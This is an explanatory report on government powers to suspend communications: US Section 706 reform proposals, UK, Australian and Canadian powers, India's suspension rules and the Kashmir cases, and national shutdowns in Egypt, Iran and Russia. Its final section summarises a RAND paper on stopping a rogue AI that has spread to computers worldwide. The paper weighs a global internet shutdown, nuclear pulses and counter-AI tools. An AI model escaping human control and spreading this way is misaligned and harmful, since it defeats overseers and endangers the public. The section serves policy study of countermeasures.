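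Even a President whose party held large majorities would therefore have needed some support from the opposition. But the deadline might have been hard to meet, because an attack serious enough to justify a shutdown could also have made it difficult for members to travel to Washington. If they could not vote in time and their leaders could not agree on an extension, even a justified order would have ended.

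The bill would have required the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to report on every order under Section 706. The GAO would also have had to produce a one-time estimate of the impact of a communications shutdown, so that Congress had some idea of the damage before a President ordered one. The government would have had to compensate providers and their customers, even if the President closed a company without taking it over. Section 706 provides no compensation in that case, either to the company or to the people who lose its service.

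Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2021. A President who used Section 706 today would therefore face no 12-hour notice rule, no 48-hour limit and no duty to choose the least restrictive measure.

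## Why democracies rarely use the suspension powers they hold

Section 706 has counterparts in other democracies. British, Australian and Canadian ministers can order a telecommunications company to stop providing a service, and US officials have a protocol for asking mobile carriers to switch off their networks in an area. India often suspends mobile data, but most democracies seldom use such powers. The few suspensions outside India, including those in London, San Francisco and New Caledonia, help explain why.

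### What the powers allow

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, section 132 | A threat to public safety or public health, or the interests of national security | A Secretary of State, acting through the regulator Ofcom | No well-known case |
| Australia, section 315 | Someone with access to a phone or internet service has caused or threatened serious harm | A senior police officer asks, and the provider may agree | Little public record |
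| Australia, section 315A | A service is prejudicial to security | The Home Affairs Minister | No well-known case |
| Canada, section 15.2 | Any threat to the telecommunications system | The Minister of Industry | In force since June 2026; first annual count due in 2027 |
| US, Standard Operating Procedure 303 | A "critical emergency", such as a threat of bombs set off by radio | State or federal homeland security officials | No publicly confirmed case |

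Section 132 of the UK's *Communications Act 2003* is the broadest of these powers. The minister needs only reasonable grounds to believe a suspension is necessary, and no judge has to approve it. Ofcom must then suspend or restrict the company's right to provide some or all of its services. The suspension lasts indefinitely unless Ofcom specifies otherwise, and the company can object or propose a remedy only after receiving the direction. Ofcom can also make the company compensate its customers for "annoyance, inconvenience or anxiety". Under the Act's *Powers to deal with emergencies*, a company that continues to provide a suspended service commits an offence.

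Australia separates the police power from the national security power. In the Australian Government's 2025 compilation of the Telecommunications Act 1997, section 315 covers emergencies such as a siege, where police may want to cut off a hostage-taker's phone. Section 315A lets the minister order a company to stop using or supplying a service, but only after the domestic intelligence agency has issued an adverse security assessment.

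Canada's power is the newest. Parliament added it to the *Telecommunications Act* (1993) through Bill C-8, *An Act respecting cyber security, amending the Telecommunications Act* (2026), which became law on 15 June 2026. The telecommunications changes took effect immediately, according to Public Safety Canada's *Government of Canada Strengthens Cyber Security and Critical Infrastructure with Royal Assent* (2026). The minister may now order a telecommunications company not to serve a named person or business, or to suspend that service for a set period. The order must respond to a threat to the telecommunications system itself, so a riot alone would not justify one.

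A parliamentary committee amended the bill to require a judge to approve these orders in advance, but the Speaker of the House of Commons struck out the amendment because it went beyond the bill's scope, according to Fasken's *Bill C‑8 Passes House of Commons Following Substantive Amendments and Speaker's Ruling* (2026). Courts can therefore review an order only after the minister has made it. But the person cut off may not know about the order, because the minister can keep it secret and then need not notify them. The minister must tell two national security review bodies about secret orders within 90 days.

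Josh Dehaas of the Canadian Constitution Foundation, a civil liberties group, warned MPs that a minister could secretly cut off a protester suspected of helping to overload a government website (Western Standard, *Cybersecurity bill becomes law after privacy concerns force major changes*). MPs later banned suspending an individual's service unless it is necessary to counter a specified technical threat. This might not protect the protester in Dehaas's example, since overloading a website is arguably a technical threat. The ban also doesn't limit the minister's separate power to prohibit service to a named person.

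The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, described the US protocol, SOP 303, in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2015) as a voluntary process for shutting down and restoring mobile service. The protocol is not a statute. When a state's homeland security adviser or federal officials request a shutdown, a national coordinating centre authenticates the request, asks them a fixed set of questions to check that the shutdown is necessary, and notifies the carriers. It follows a similar process to restore service.

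The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, requested the protocol in 2012. DHS first said it could not find it, then found it and withheld almost all of it. DHS argued that an attacker who knew the procedure could impersonate an official and interfere with a shutdown. The D.C. Circuit accepted this argument but told the lower court to consider whether DHS could release any parts. The case was about disclosure, so the judges did not decide whether the government can legally shut down a mobile network. The questions that officials must answer before a shutdown remain secret.

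### London, San Francisco and New Caledonia

On 7 July 2005, suicide bombers attacked three Underground trains and a bus in London, and mobile networks became congested as people tried to reach one another. Britain had a system called Access Overload Control, which could restrict a mobile network in a chosen area to phones with registered SIM cards. It was intended to keep the network free for emergency responders.

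According to a 2006 report by the London Assembly's 7 July Review Committee, the senior officials coordinating the response had decided against restricting mobile network access, partly because they feared causing panic and partly because they were not sure the right people had registered phones. The City of London Police nevertheless asked the operator O2 to restrict its network within a kilometre of Aldgate station. The restriction lasted from about noon until 4.45 pm, and O2 estimated that hundreds of thousands of calls failed, perhaps more than a million.

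The committee also found that ambulance managers relied heavily on mobile phones that day and that congestion had already made it hard for them to communicate. The restriction could help responders with registered phones, but it would cut off colleagues without them. The police had used the power against the decision of the group in charge and without settling who was on the allowlist.

The London bombings also led to SOP 303. The bombers carried the explosives themselves and died in the attacks, so a mobile shutdown would probably not have stopped them, though the D.C. Circuit wrote that they used mobile phones to detonate the explosives remotely. Officials in New York cut mobile service in several road tunnels that month, coordinating little with the carriers. A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications then called for a single national process for deciding on such shutdowns.

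In August 2011 the Bay Area Rapid Transit agency (BART) expected a protest in its San Francisco stations over a fatal shooting by its police. For about three hours, it switched off the equipment that provided mobile service underground, saying that protesters planned to coordinate by phone and that crowded platforms would be dangerous. BART controlled the equipment, so it didn't need the carriers to act. Passengers who had nothing to do with the protest also lost service and could not call 911 from their mobile phones.

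The FCC responded cautiously. Its chairman, Julius Genachowski, welcomed a policy BART adopted in December 2011 that limited future shutdowns to extraordinary circumstances. In March 2012 the FCC asked the public when, if ever, authorities should be able to interrupt mobile service, but this did not lead to national rules. The FCC did not penalise BART. California went further in 2013 with a law that generally requires a court order before a public body interrupts communications to protect public safety.

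France's block on TikTok in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, was narrower because it left the network running. Deadly riots broke out there in May 2024 over a plan to change who could vote in local elections. The prime minister, Gabriel Attal, decided on the block on 14 May, and the territory's telecommunications office helped impose it the next day. Attal lifted it on 29 May, two days after the state of emergency had ended.

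Rights groups and several residents asked for an urgent suspension of the block. A judge refused because they had not shown that it harmed them immediately and concretely, according to *TikTok in New Caledonia* from the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The court annulled Attal's decision the following April, ten months after TikTok had returned (Conseil d'État, 2025).

French emergency law lets the interior minister block online services that incite or glorify terrorism, but that was not why Attal blocked TikTok. The court nevertheless accepted that he could act without a specific statute, under a doctrine of "exceptional circumstances" that dates from the First World War. The Conseil d'État's *In exceptional circumstances, the government may temporarily suspend access* summarises the conditions:

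- The suspension must be essential for dealing with particularly serious events.
- No technical alternative that does less harm to rights is available.
- The suspension lasts only as long as it takes to identify and introduce such an alternative.

The court accepted that the riots were serious enough, that TikTok had helped to spread calls for violence, and that no milder measure was immediately available. But Attal had set no end date and linked the block only to continuing disorder. He should have limited it to the time needed to find a milder measure, such as blocking some of TikTok's functions, possibly with the company's help. This condition would also suit a halt order, since the provider of a hosted model may be able to disable one capability while leaving the rest available.

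La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group and one of the challengers, argued that human rights treaties allow restrictions on expression only where the law provides for them. The judges replied that their long-established case law was foreseeable enough to serve as a legal basis. Verfassungsblog (2025) criticises the court for confirming that the government can use the doctrine even when a statutory emergency regime is in force. Although the government lost the case, the ruling gave it a clearer legal basis for blocking a service in a future emergency.

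### Why governments hold back

The best-documented reason is that emergency services and the public need the same network. The US advisory committee wanted a national process partly because of the "serious impact on access by the public to emergency communications services". EPIC's *Plaintiff's Reply Brief in Support of Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2013) makes a similar point about 911 calls, and London's coordinators worried about which of their own responders would stay connected.

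The concern about cutting off emergency calls applies less to AI services than to networks. Emergency calls do not pass through a hosted model, so officials could stop the model without preventing anyone from calling an ambulance. They would have more reason to hesitate if hospitals or emergency call centres had come to rely on it.

Police can also lose intelligence when a shutdown stops people communicating. During the riots in England in August 2011, the prime minister, David Cameron, said the government would look at whether to stop people using social media to plan violence. Tim Godwin, the acting head of London's Metropolitan Police, told a parliamentary committee that he had considered asking for social networks to be switched off. He decided against it because they were a useful source of intelligence and switching them off was legally very questionable. The government soon dropped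 the idea.

Godwin's legal doubts about social networks were reasonable, because section 132 may not cover them. But the section clearly covers mobile networks, and British ministers do not routinely suspend those either. France imposed a suspension without a specific statute. Doubts about legal authority can discourage a particular suspension, but they do not explain why governments also leave clear powers unused.

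The evidence that fear of political backlash deters democracies from using these powers is mostly circumstantial. After riots in mainland France in 2023, President Macron told mayors that the authorities might need to cut off social networks when things got out of control. The Local reported that his government then played this down, saying he had only been discussing ideas. BART's shutdown provoked further protests in its stations the following week. Both episodes show that such measures can be unpopular, but not that this fear has stopped ministers from using them.

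Governments also have narrower tools. Australian agencies can use section 313(3) of the Telecommunications Act to ask internet providers to block individual websites, and Mitch Fifield (2017), then the communications minister, issued guidelines for its use. Canada's minister can order a company to fix a security weakness or stop using a product without suspending anyone's service. These tools make suspension less necessary, although there is little direct evidence that officials chose them over suspension. They can also block more than intended, as in 2013, when Australia's financial regulator tried to block fraudulent websites and cut off more than a thousand unrelated ones.

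### Whether an unused power is safe

One optimistic explanation is that governments understand how harmful these powers are and save them for extreme cases. The legal scholar Elizabeth Goitein, quoted by West, credits past presidents' "baseline commitment to liberal democracy" with preventing wholesale abuse of US emergency powers, but warns that a future president may not share it. Section 132 similarly leaves a great deal to the minister's judgement. India's frequent suspensions show that democracies do not always use such powers sparingly.

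Officials might also use an unfamiliar power badly. West argues that without a clear legal mechanism, a president facing a major cyberattack might stretch existing powers, which would almost certainly weaken the response. The few known suspensions partly support this concern. London police restricted a network against the coordinators' decision, BART cut off passengers because it expected a protest, and Attal blocked TikTok with no end date.

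These cases are too few to show how suspensions usually turn out, and controversial ones are more likely to become public. The record is also harder to judge because SOP 303 is mostly secret and Canadian ministers can issue secret orders. Leaving a power unused may reflect restraint, but it is weak evidence that officials could use the power well. Exercises would let them practise checking an order, deciding who stays connected and restoring service, all without cutting anyone off. A fixed end date for any suspension would still limit the damage if they made the wrong decision in a real emergency.

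## India's internet suspension rules and their record

India suspends internet access more often than any other democracy, although its rules contain safeguards that the British and Canadian powers lack. Officials must give reasons for each order, publish it and limit it to 15 days. A committee of senior civil servants must then review the order.

### How officials issue an order today

The government's power to suspend internet services comes from section 20 of the Telecommunications Act 2023, which took effect on 26 June 2024, according to The Free Press Journal's *Government Can Take Control Of All Telecom Networks In Times Of Emergency*. Section 20 requires a public emergency, or that the suspension be in the interest of public safety (Indian Kanoon, *Section 20 in The Telecommunications Act, 2023*, 2023). The government must also consider the suspension "necessary or expedient" for India's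 sovereignty, defence and security, foreign relations or public order, or to prevent incitement to an offence. The section does not define "public emergency" or "public safety".

The Department of Telecommunications' *Temporary Suspension of Services Rules, 2024* let a state government stop mobile data in a district, for example after a riot, without a judge's approval. The state's home secretary, the civil servant in charge of its home department, must sign the order. (The Union Home Secretary signs for the central government.) Before signing, the home secretary must consider whether any other reasonable means would work. The order must state the reasons, area, type of service and duration, and the government must publish it. A police officer of at least superintendent rank then sends it to the employee each phone company has designated to receive such orders, and the company cuts the data.

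If "unavoidable circumstances" prevent the home secretary from issuing the order, a senior official authorised by the home secretary may issue it instead. That order lapses unless the home secretary confirms it within 24 hours.

The review committee must receive a copy of any suspension order within 24 hours. In a state, its members are the chief secretary (the state's most senior civil servant), the law secretary, and one other secretary who does not run the home department. The committee must meet within five days and record whether the order complied with the Act. If it thinks the order did not comply, it may set the order aside.

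The 15-day limit applies to each order, and the rules do not limit the number of consecutive orders. Because each order expires on its own, officials don't have to show that the district is calm before service resumes, but they must sign and publish a new order to keep service suspended. The committee's deadline is a bigger problem for short suspensions, because if the riot order lasts three days, service may be back before the committee meets.

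Section 20 covers telecommunications services. The government blocks particular websites under section 69A of the Information Technology Act 2000, and it would probably use the same section to block a single AI assistant that users reach through a website.

### How the rules changed

Before 2017, officials shut down the internet under section 144 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, which gave magistrates a general power to act against anticipated danger. In 2015 the Gujarat High Court upheld a magistrate's order blocking mobile internet, and the Supreme Court dismissed an appeal the following year.

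In 2017 the central government issued separate suspension rules under the Telegraph Act of 1885. Section 5(2) of that Act had almost the same grounds as section 20 of the 2023 Act, but it referred to stopping "messages", while the 2023 Act expressly mentions suspending services. The safeguards have changed more than the grounds since the Department of Telecommunications' *Temporary Suspension of Telecom Services (Public Emergency or Public Safety) Rules, 2017* (2017).

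| | Section 144 | 2017 rules as issued | 2024 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | A magistrate | Union or state home secretary | Union or state home secretary |
| Longest order | Two months; the state could add up to six | No limit | 15 days |
| Publication | Service on the people affected, or a public proclamation | No requirement | Required |
| Duty to consider alternatives | None in the text | None in the text | Required |
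| Review | The magistrate or the state could cancel the order | Committee met within five working days, with no stated power to cancel | Committee meets within five days and may cancel |

The 15-day limit dates from an amendment in 2020. The Supreme Court had ruled earlier that year, in a case about Kashmir, that the government could not suspend the internet indefinitely.

### Kashmir and *Anuradha Bhasin*

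On 4 August 2019 the authorities cut mobile networks, landlines and internet access in the Kashmir valley. The next day the central government moved to end Jammu and Kashmir's special constitutional status. Anuradha Bhasin, executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, asked the Supreme Court to restore communications. She said the restrictions had stopped her from publishing the paper's Srinagar edition from 6 August to 11 October. Ghulam Nabi Azad, an opposition politician, brought a similar case.

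The judges had trouble obtaining the orders they were supposed to review. The government first claimed that the orders were privileged. It then dropped the claim but produced only samples, saying that there were too many orders to produce and that officials were changing them from day to day. The court did not accept this excuse, but it still decided the case after seeing only eight of the communications orders. Police inspectors general had signed four of them, and the other four were confirmation orders signed by the home department.

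The court ruled on 10 January 2020. Ramana (2020), in *Anuradha Bhasin versus Union of India and Ors*, wrote for the three judges that the constitution protects speech and trade carried on over the internet, so any suspension has to be proportionate. The court directed the authorities to:

- publish all current and future suspension orders, so that people could challenge them;
- review every existing order at once and revoke any that broke the law;
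- have the review committee look at a continuing suspension again within seven working days of its last review, until the government filled the gaps in the 2017 rules;
- consider immediately restoring access to hospital services, government websites and limited online banking.

The government had argued that it lacked the technology to block social media without shutting down the rest of the internet. Ramana replied that accepting this argument would give the government a "free pass" to shut down the whole internet every time.

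The court did not decide whether internet access is itself a fundamental right, or whether the 2017 rules were constitutional, because the parties had not argued either point. It also accepted that a restriction on speech can sometimes be a complete prohibition. Global Freedom of Expression's *Anuradha Bhasin v Union of India & Ors* (2020) therefore summarises the ruling as allowing a complete shutdown if it is temporary, necessary and proportionate.

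The judges sent the Kashmir orders back, with better instructions, to the officials who had imposed the restrictions, rather than cancelling them. SFLC.in, a legal group that campaigns for digital rights, described the result in *SC judgment* as "limited relief for Kashmir".

The authorities restored service slowly. According to Internet Society's *Regional shutdown*, they had allowed landlines from 18 August 2019 and mobile phones on monthly contracts from 14 October. Four days after the judgment, they allowed fixed-line internet for hospitals and other essential institutions in Kashmir, and let some mobile users in Jammu reach an allowlist of websites over slow 2G connections. They extended 2G to every district on 24 January 2020, still with an allowlist and without social media. The list grew from 329 sites at the end of January to 1,674 in late February. On 4 March they dropped the allowlist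 but kept mobile data at 2G speed.

The Internet Society counts 213 days without internet. Its count runs to early March, so it includes about seven weeks when some users could reach the listed sites.

When the pandemic began, doctors, teachers and students in Jammu and Kashmir had to work with 2G. Three petitioners, including an association of private schools, asked the Supreme Court of India to restore 4G. The same three judges decided the case, *Foundation for Media Professionals versus Union Territory of Jammu and Kashmir* (2020), on 11 May. They observed that officials had given no reasons for restricting every district. Under *Anuradha Bhasin*, a restriction should cover only the areas that need it. But the judges again left the orders in force, this time because of militant violence.

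The court also thought the issue too important for the ordinary review committee, which had only state-level members, and set up a special committee under the Union Home Secretary. This put the official who signs the central government's suspension orders in charge of a review, although the 2017 rules kept a state's home secretary off the state's review committee, presumably because that official signs the state's orders.

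The administration restored 4G in two districts, Ganderbal and Udhampur, in August 2020, NDTV reported. It restored 4G everywhere else on 5 February 2021, eighteen months after the original cut. JURIST's *India government restores 4G internet in Jammu and Kashmir* (2021) quotes the order, which cites the special committee's advice.

### The government's case for the power

Tushar Mehta, the Solicitor General, told the court in *Anuradha Bhasin* that the state's first duty was to protect lives. He argued that social media lets people spread false images and incite violence much faster than newspapers do, and that some of the messages came from abroad. He said officials could not separate troublemakers from everyone else, and that an attempt in 2017 to block only certain sites had failed. He argued that the officers on the ground, who had the information, should decide how much restriction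 was necessary. The Attorney General, K. K. Venugopal, added that the government had taken similar steps in 2016 after security forces killed a militant, and that it would have been foolish to take no precautions in 2019.

This is a reasonable argument for acting quickly when violence is likely. It is less convincing for an eighteen-month restriction, because officials had time to develop a narrower one. Ramana similarly wrote that the state should at least have tried to find out whether it could block social media alone.

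In the 4G case, Mehta cited 108 terrorist incidents in Jammu and Kashmir between 5 August 2019 and 25 April 2020, in which 30 civilians died. The petitioners did not dispute these figures, which establish that the danger was real. But all the incidents happened while the restrictions were in force, so the figures don't show whether slow internet prevented others. The petitioners argued that terrorism had declined since the internet came to the region, but many other things changed over the same years, so the decline doesn't show how the internet affected terrorism. Researchers have since studied the question more systematically.

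### Missing orders and examination shutdowns

Many states did not follow the publication rule. A 2023 report by Human Rights Watch and the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, found that 18 states had shut down the internet at least once in the three years after *Anuradha Bhasin*, and that 11 of them had not published their suspension orders. People in those states could still go to court, but without knowing the official reasons for the shutdowns.

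In December 2021 the parliamentary committee on communications and information technology reported that neither the telecommunications department nor the home ministry kept records of the shutdowns that states ordered. Without records, the central government could not tell how often states were using the power, whether suspensions worked, or whether states were complying with the Supreme Court's directions. The committee recommended a central database.

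The parliamentary committee also criticised states for using shutdowns in routine policing and to stop cheating in examinations. The 2023 report counted 127 shutdowns over the three years it covered, and attributed 37 to examinations and 18 to communal violence. Examination shutdowns are hard to justify under the legal test. Cheating may be an offence, but the law refers to preventing *incitement* to an offence, and officials would also have to explain why an examination amounts to a public emergency or endangers public safety.

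Courts stopped some of these shutdowns. In March 2022 the Calcutta High Court suspended a West Bengal order that had cut internet access in several districts during school examinations. In September 2024 the state of Jharkhand cut mobile data for a government recruitment test. The state's High Court declined to intervene on the first day, when broadband was still available. When the state also cut broadband the next day, the court ordered it to restore service and not to suspend the internet for another examination without the court's permission.

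The dispute over publication also returned to the Supreme Court, which in February 2024 told Jammu and Kashmir to publish its review orders, though not the committee's deliberations. The central government published draft suspension rules that August. *Rules and Regulations Review*, by PRS Legislative Research, a non-profit that analyses legislation for Indian lawmakers, pointed out that the draft did not require committees to publish their findings and that this might conflict with the court's directions. The final rules do not require it either.

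### Why the number of shutdowns has fallen

Rosson and Anthonio, in *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, counted 65 shutdowns in India in 2025 for Access Now. This was the second-highest total in the world, after Myanmar's 95, but India's lowest since 2017, according to The Wire. Access Now originally published these annual totals for India, though it sometimes revises them when new information appears:

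| 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 134 | 121 | 109 | 106 | 84 | 116 | 84 | 65 |

Access Now counts blocks on messaging apps as shutdowns, so its totals don't correspond exactly to the number of suspension orders. The totals also don't measure duration, so a cut of a few hours in one district can add as much as one that lasts for months.

Part of the fall is probably due to fewer examination shutdowns. India averaged about 12 a year between 2020 and 2022, based on the 2023 report's figures, but it is not among the six countries where Rosson and Anthonio recorded them in 2025. The Jharkhand ruling did not bind other states, but it may have discouraged them. The amount of unrest also affects the number of shutdowns. The 2023 peak was partly due to ethnic violence in the north-eastern state of Manipur, where the authorities kept extending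 a shutdown for months.

The 2024 rules are a weaker explanation for the fall in shutdowns. They came into force in November 2024, shortly before the lowest total, but PRS found the draft similar to the existing rules, under which states had ordered far more shutdowns. Officials may also have used other restrictions instead. The Wire reports that police in Kashmir arrested around 800 people after officials banned unauthorised VPNs.

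Some of the fall may not be real. Rosson and Anthonio rely on technical measurements, news reports and personal accounts, and warn that they may have missed some shutdowns. A brief local cut to mobile data is easy to miss if the state does not publish the order.

### Review by a committee of officials

All three members of a state's review committee work for the government whose home department issued the order. PRS raised a concern about the same arrangement in the committees that review phone-tapping orders, whose members also all come from the executive. The parliamentary committee had recommended adding retired judges and other people from outside government, but under the 2024 rules the members are still all officials.

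Officials have some advantages as reviewers, since they can see secret intelligence and can meet without waiting for anyone to bring a case. The special committee on Kashmir did more than approve the restrictions. Its work led to the 4G trial, and its advice preceded the full restoration. But full restoration took almost nine months, and the Supreme Court had identified the main defect in the orders, the lack of reasons for covering every district, on the day it created the committee.

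In the examination cases, judges stopped the shutdowns, and in Jharkhand they did so within two days, well before a review committee would have had to meet. Judges were much more reluctant to overrule officials on security in Kashmir, where an effective committee would have been most useful. The committees have had the power to set aside an order only since 2024. They do not have to publish their findings, so people outside government cannot reliably find out whether any committee has used this power.

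## Cutting off a whole country, and whether that would stop an AI system

Indian officials usually suspend the internet in one district or state at a time. To cut off a whole country, a government has to control every network's links to the rest of the world, which is much easier where only one or two organisations run them. Governments have done this to suppress protests and to control information in wartime. More recently, policy researchers have asked whether a much larger cut could stop an out-of-control AI system.

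### How a government disconnects a country

A government usually begins a national shutdown by ordering phone companies and internet providers to cut service. These companies need a licence to run their networks, and the licence, or the law behind it, commonly requires them to obey government instructions in an emergency. A company that refuses risks losing its licence, and the police can arrest its staff or seize its equipment. During the protests against President Mubarak in January 2011, Egypt's authorities told all mobile operators to suspend service in selected areas. Vodafone said that Egyptian law allowed the authorities to issue the order and required the company to comply.

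Egypt's internet providers left their cables intact and disconnected their customers by withdrawing routes, the Border Gateway Protocol announcements that tell other networks how to reach those customers. Renesys, a company that monitored internet routing, recorded the withdrawal of about 3,500 Egyptian routes shortly after midnight on 28 January. The large providers went offline one after another over roughly 20 minutes, which suggests that officials contacted each company separately and had no central switch. One smaller provider, Noor, whose customers included the Egyptian stock exchange, kept its 83 routes until late on 31 January. The providers announced their routes again on 2 February.

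Route withdrawal is quick but crude. Filterwatch's *IRAN* (2026), a technical report from a project that monitors Iranian censorship, calls it "blunt force" because the authorities cannot choose which users stay connected. A government that controls the international gateways, where domestic networks connect to foreign ones, can be more selective by leaving the routes in place and blocking all traffic at the gateways except to and from approved addresses.

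A government can also switch off mobile data alone, region by region. Operators disable data at the cell towers in the chosen area, and fixed lines keep working. Iran did this in 2022, during protests over the death of Mahsa Amini. For 13 days in a row, its three main mobile networks went down from 4 pm until around midnight, and some of the lost traffic moved to fixed lines. Filterwatch sees this as an attempt to make organising harder without facing the full economic and political consequences of a national shutdown.

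### Iran's gateways and domestic network

Iran's connections to the outside world pass mainly through two organisations (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026, *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown*). The state-owned Telecommunication Infrastructure Company carries most of the traffic, and a research institute serves universities. Behind these gateways the government has built the National Information Network, a domestic network with its own search engines, messaging apps and government services. According to *How Iran’s National Information Network Works*, gateways inside this network also let the authorities filter domestic traffic, whether or not the country is online.

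Iran's methods have changed considerably since 2019:

| Shutdown | Main method | What kept working | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Route withdrawal | The domestic network, for most users | About a week |
| September–October 2022 | Nightly cuts to mobile networks | Fixed lines | About 100 hours over 13 days |
| June 2025 | Filtering at the gateway | The domestic network and some circumvention tools | Four days to two weeks, depending on the source |
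| January 2026 | Filtering at the gateway, plus cuts to domestic services | Almost nothing at first | About 20 days |
| From 28 February 2026 | Filtering at the gateway, with allowlists | The domestic network, and full access for approved users | About 88 days |

From 29 December 2025, Iran's authorities slowed or cut connections in areas where people were protesting. On 8 January 2026, as the protests grew, they cut off the whole country. The state company withdrew its routes for IPv6, the newer addressing system, which carries a minority of Iran's traffic. About 98 per cent of the routes for the older system remained, but filters at the edge of the network stopped almost all traffic on them within a little over two hours. The authorities also cut the domestic network, landlines and even the SIM cards that normally give officials unrestricted access.

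The Iranian authorities were better prepared when the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February. International traffic fell more than 98 per cent below the previous week's level, according to Cloudflare data in Filterwatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026), while the domestic network ran with little disruption. News agencies published a list of sites that people could still use, including maps, translators and domestic messaging apps. Selected people and state-linked media kept full access to the global internet through "white" SIM cards. In April the government introduced Internet Pro, which gives state bodies and authorised businesses unfiltered access, according to *From War to Sovereignty* (2026) by IODA, a project that measures internet outages. SBS (2026) reported that NetBlocks, another monitoring group, called Iran the first country to lose internet connectivity by reverting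 to a national network.

Service began to return in late May, but estimates of the recovery differ widely. Cloudflare (2026) measured traffic on 26 May at 40 per cent of the year's highest level. Two days later, data from the network analytics company Kentik showed international traffic at about 60 per cent of its level before 8 January. Some monitoring services reported network capacity at 86 per cent of its earlier level. Filterwatch (2026) argues that part of the gap arose because the authorities reopened gateways and exchange points to make the recovery look more complete to automated monitors. VOA's *Mobile internet tariffs in Iran rise by 40%* (2026) reports that the government was still restricting access in October and cites Freedom House's warning of a "two-tier" internet.

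### What goes wrong with Russia's allowlist

Russia began shutting down mobile internet in spring 2025, saying this protected public events and made Ukrainian drones less accurate. Fixed lines and Wi-Fi generally keep working, but mobile networks carry 50 to 70 per cent of the country's data, according to OSW's *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns* (2026). *Kremlin Tests Out Its 'Nuclear Option' for the Internet in Russia* (Zair-Bek, 2026) reports that when mobile service went down in central Moscow in March 2026, couriers stopped working and shops could not use their bank terminals.

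To reduce this kind of damage, the Digital Development Ministry keeps an allowlist of services that stay available during mobile shutdowns. The ministry starts with popular Russian sites, considers proposals from federal and regional authorities, and agrees the list with the security agencies. The list grew from more than 500 services in April 2026 to more than 900 by November. The minister, Maksut Shadayev, then said the list was close to the limit of what operators could technically support, according to Kommersant's *Шадаев заявил о близости предела для расширения «белого списка»* (2026).

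Officials' idea of what is essential can be odd. The early white list in Global Voices' *Inside-net* (2025) included KinoPoisk, a film streaming service, but the ministry did not add LizaAlert, a volunteer organisation that searches for missing people, until April 2026. Meduza's *Russia adds propagandist Vladimir Solovyov's channel to 'white list'* (2026) reports that the same update added another online cinema and the channel of the propagandist Vladimir Solovyov.

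A service on the state-approved list may still not work during a shutdown. During the shutdown in Moscow in May 2026, residents had trouble with banking, delivery and taxi apps, and some taxi drivers moved outside the ring road to get a connection. Two months earlier, The Record's *Moscow seeks to limit internet to state-approved websites amid ongoing outages* had listed taxi and delivery apps among the approved services. These apps may have had trouble because they relied on mapping, payment or login servers that were not on the list.

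Officials can also overlook uses of the internet other than websites. Parents have been unable to monitor their diabetic children remotely, according to the news agency UNB. A separate rule blocks SIM cards that have recently been abroad or inactive, and this has caused problems for utility meters and cars that connect through mobile networks.

The allowlist also lets in things that officials want to keep out. Companies vet a site when it first connects, but its owner can later change the content. A source told Meduza (2026) that someone could register an online shop and then use it to offer a VPN. In August 2026 the ministry moved to stop unapproved organisations from using addresses on the list.

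The allowlist was supposed to apply only during shutdowns, but those have become almost continuous in some areas. *Russia's mobile internet 'whitelist' mode has quietly become permanent* (Aris, 2026) reports that only 30.5 per cent of mobile sessions in the Central Federal District, which includes Moscow, were free of restrictions in July 2026. Mobile traffic in some regions fell by 40 per cent in the first half of the year, according to *Россияне массово отказываются от мобильного интернета* (CNews, 2026).

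Officials have also broadened their reasons for the cuts. In October 2026 the ministry warned of restrictions in central Moscow during two international summits, according to CNews' *В центре Москвы начались проблемы с мобильным интернетом. Они продлятся три дня* (2026). In Buryatia, about 4,500 kilometres from Ukraine, the head of the regional government said the restrictions would last until the war ends. He pointed to a June 2025 operation in which Ukraine launched small drones from trailers near Russian airfields. But Buryatia has had no drone alerts during the full-scale war, according to UA.News' *W Buriacji dostęp do mobilnego internetu będzie blokowany do końca wojny*. The end of the war is a condition for restoring access, but it has no date and does not depend on the danger in the region.

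### The global count

The KeepItOn coalition, which Access Now coordinates, documented at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and the most since it started counting in 2016. Conflict was the most common trigger, with 125 shutdowns in 14 countries, according to Access Now's *Rising and resisting in the darkness* (2026). Governments also shut down the internet during protests, elections and exams. Tanzania, for example, cut access for five days around its October 2025 election, while security forces killed protesters. At the start of 2026, 75 shutdowns in 33 countries were still in effect, up from 54 in 26 countries a year earlier.

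The coalition's global total, like its figures for India, includes incidents of any length and blocks on messaging apps. It also includes cases in which a perpetrator cuts off people in another country. The coalition attributed 76 of Myanmar's 95 shutdowns to the military regime and the rest to eight other perpetrators. The global total therefore covers more than government orders to shut down internet or phone service.

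In another respect, the total is probably much too low. The coalition checks incidents before adding them, and had logged only 20 by Russian authorities for 2025, three of them in Ukraine. Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* acknowledges that Russia may have imposed hundreds or even thousands of disruptions that year. Russia could account for more shutdowns than the rest of the world combined, depending on how the coalition groups those disruptions.

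Access Now published its count of 2025 shutdowns in March 2026, so a comparable figure for 2026 is unlikely before spring 2027. That figure would be a poor measure of what changed in 2026, because Iran's 88-day shutdown could count as one incident and Russia's near-permanent restrictions are hard to divide into incidents. UA.News reports mobile cuts in 60 to 70 Russian regions every day.

### RAND's analysis of a global shutdown

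In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the US policy research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines whether the United States could shut down the global internet to stop an AI system. He assumes an extreme case, in which an AI outside human control has spread, or is about to spread, to computers around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. He considers only measures that the United States could take alone and at short notice. This excludes local steps such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he thinks authorities might prefer when they can identify specific targets.

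Vermeer compares an internet shutdown with two other options. The first is to explode nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground with an electromagnetic pulse. He estimates that strongly affecting a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Buildings might still shield the computers, and other nuclear powers could mistake the operation for an attack. The second is to release specialised AI tools to take computing power away from the rogue AI or hunt it down. Vermeer considers these tools more promising but speculative, and warns that people might lose control of them too.

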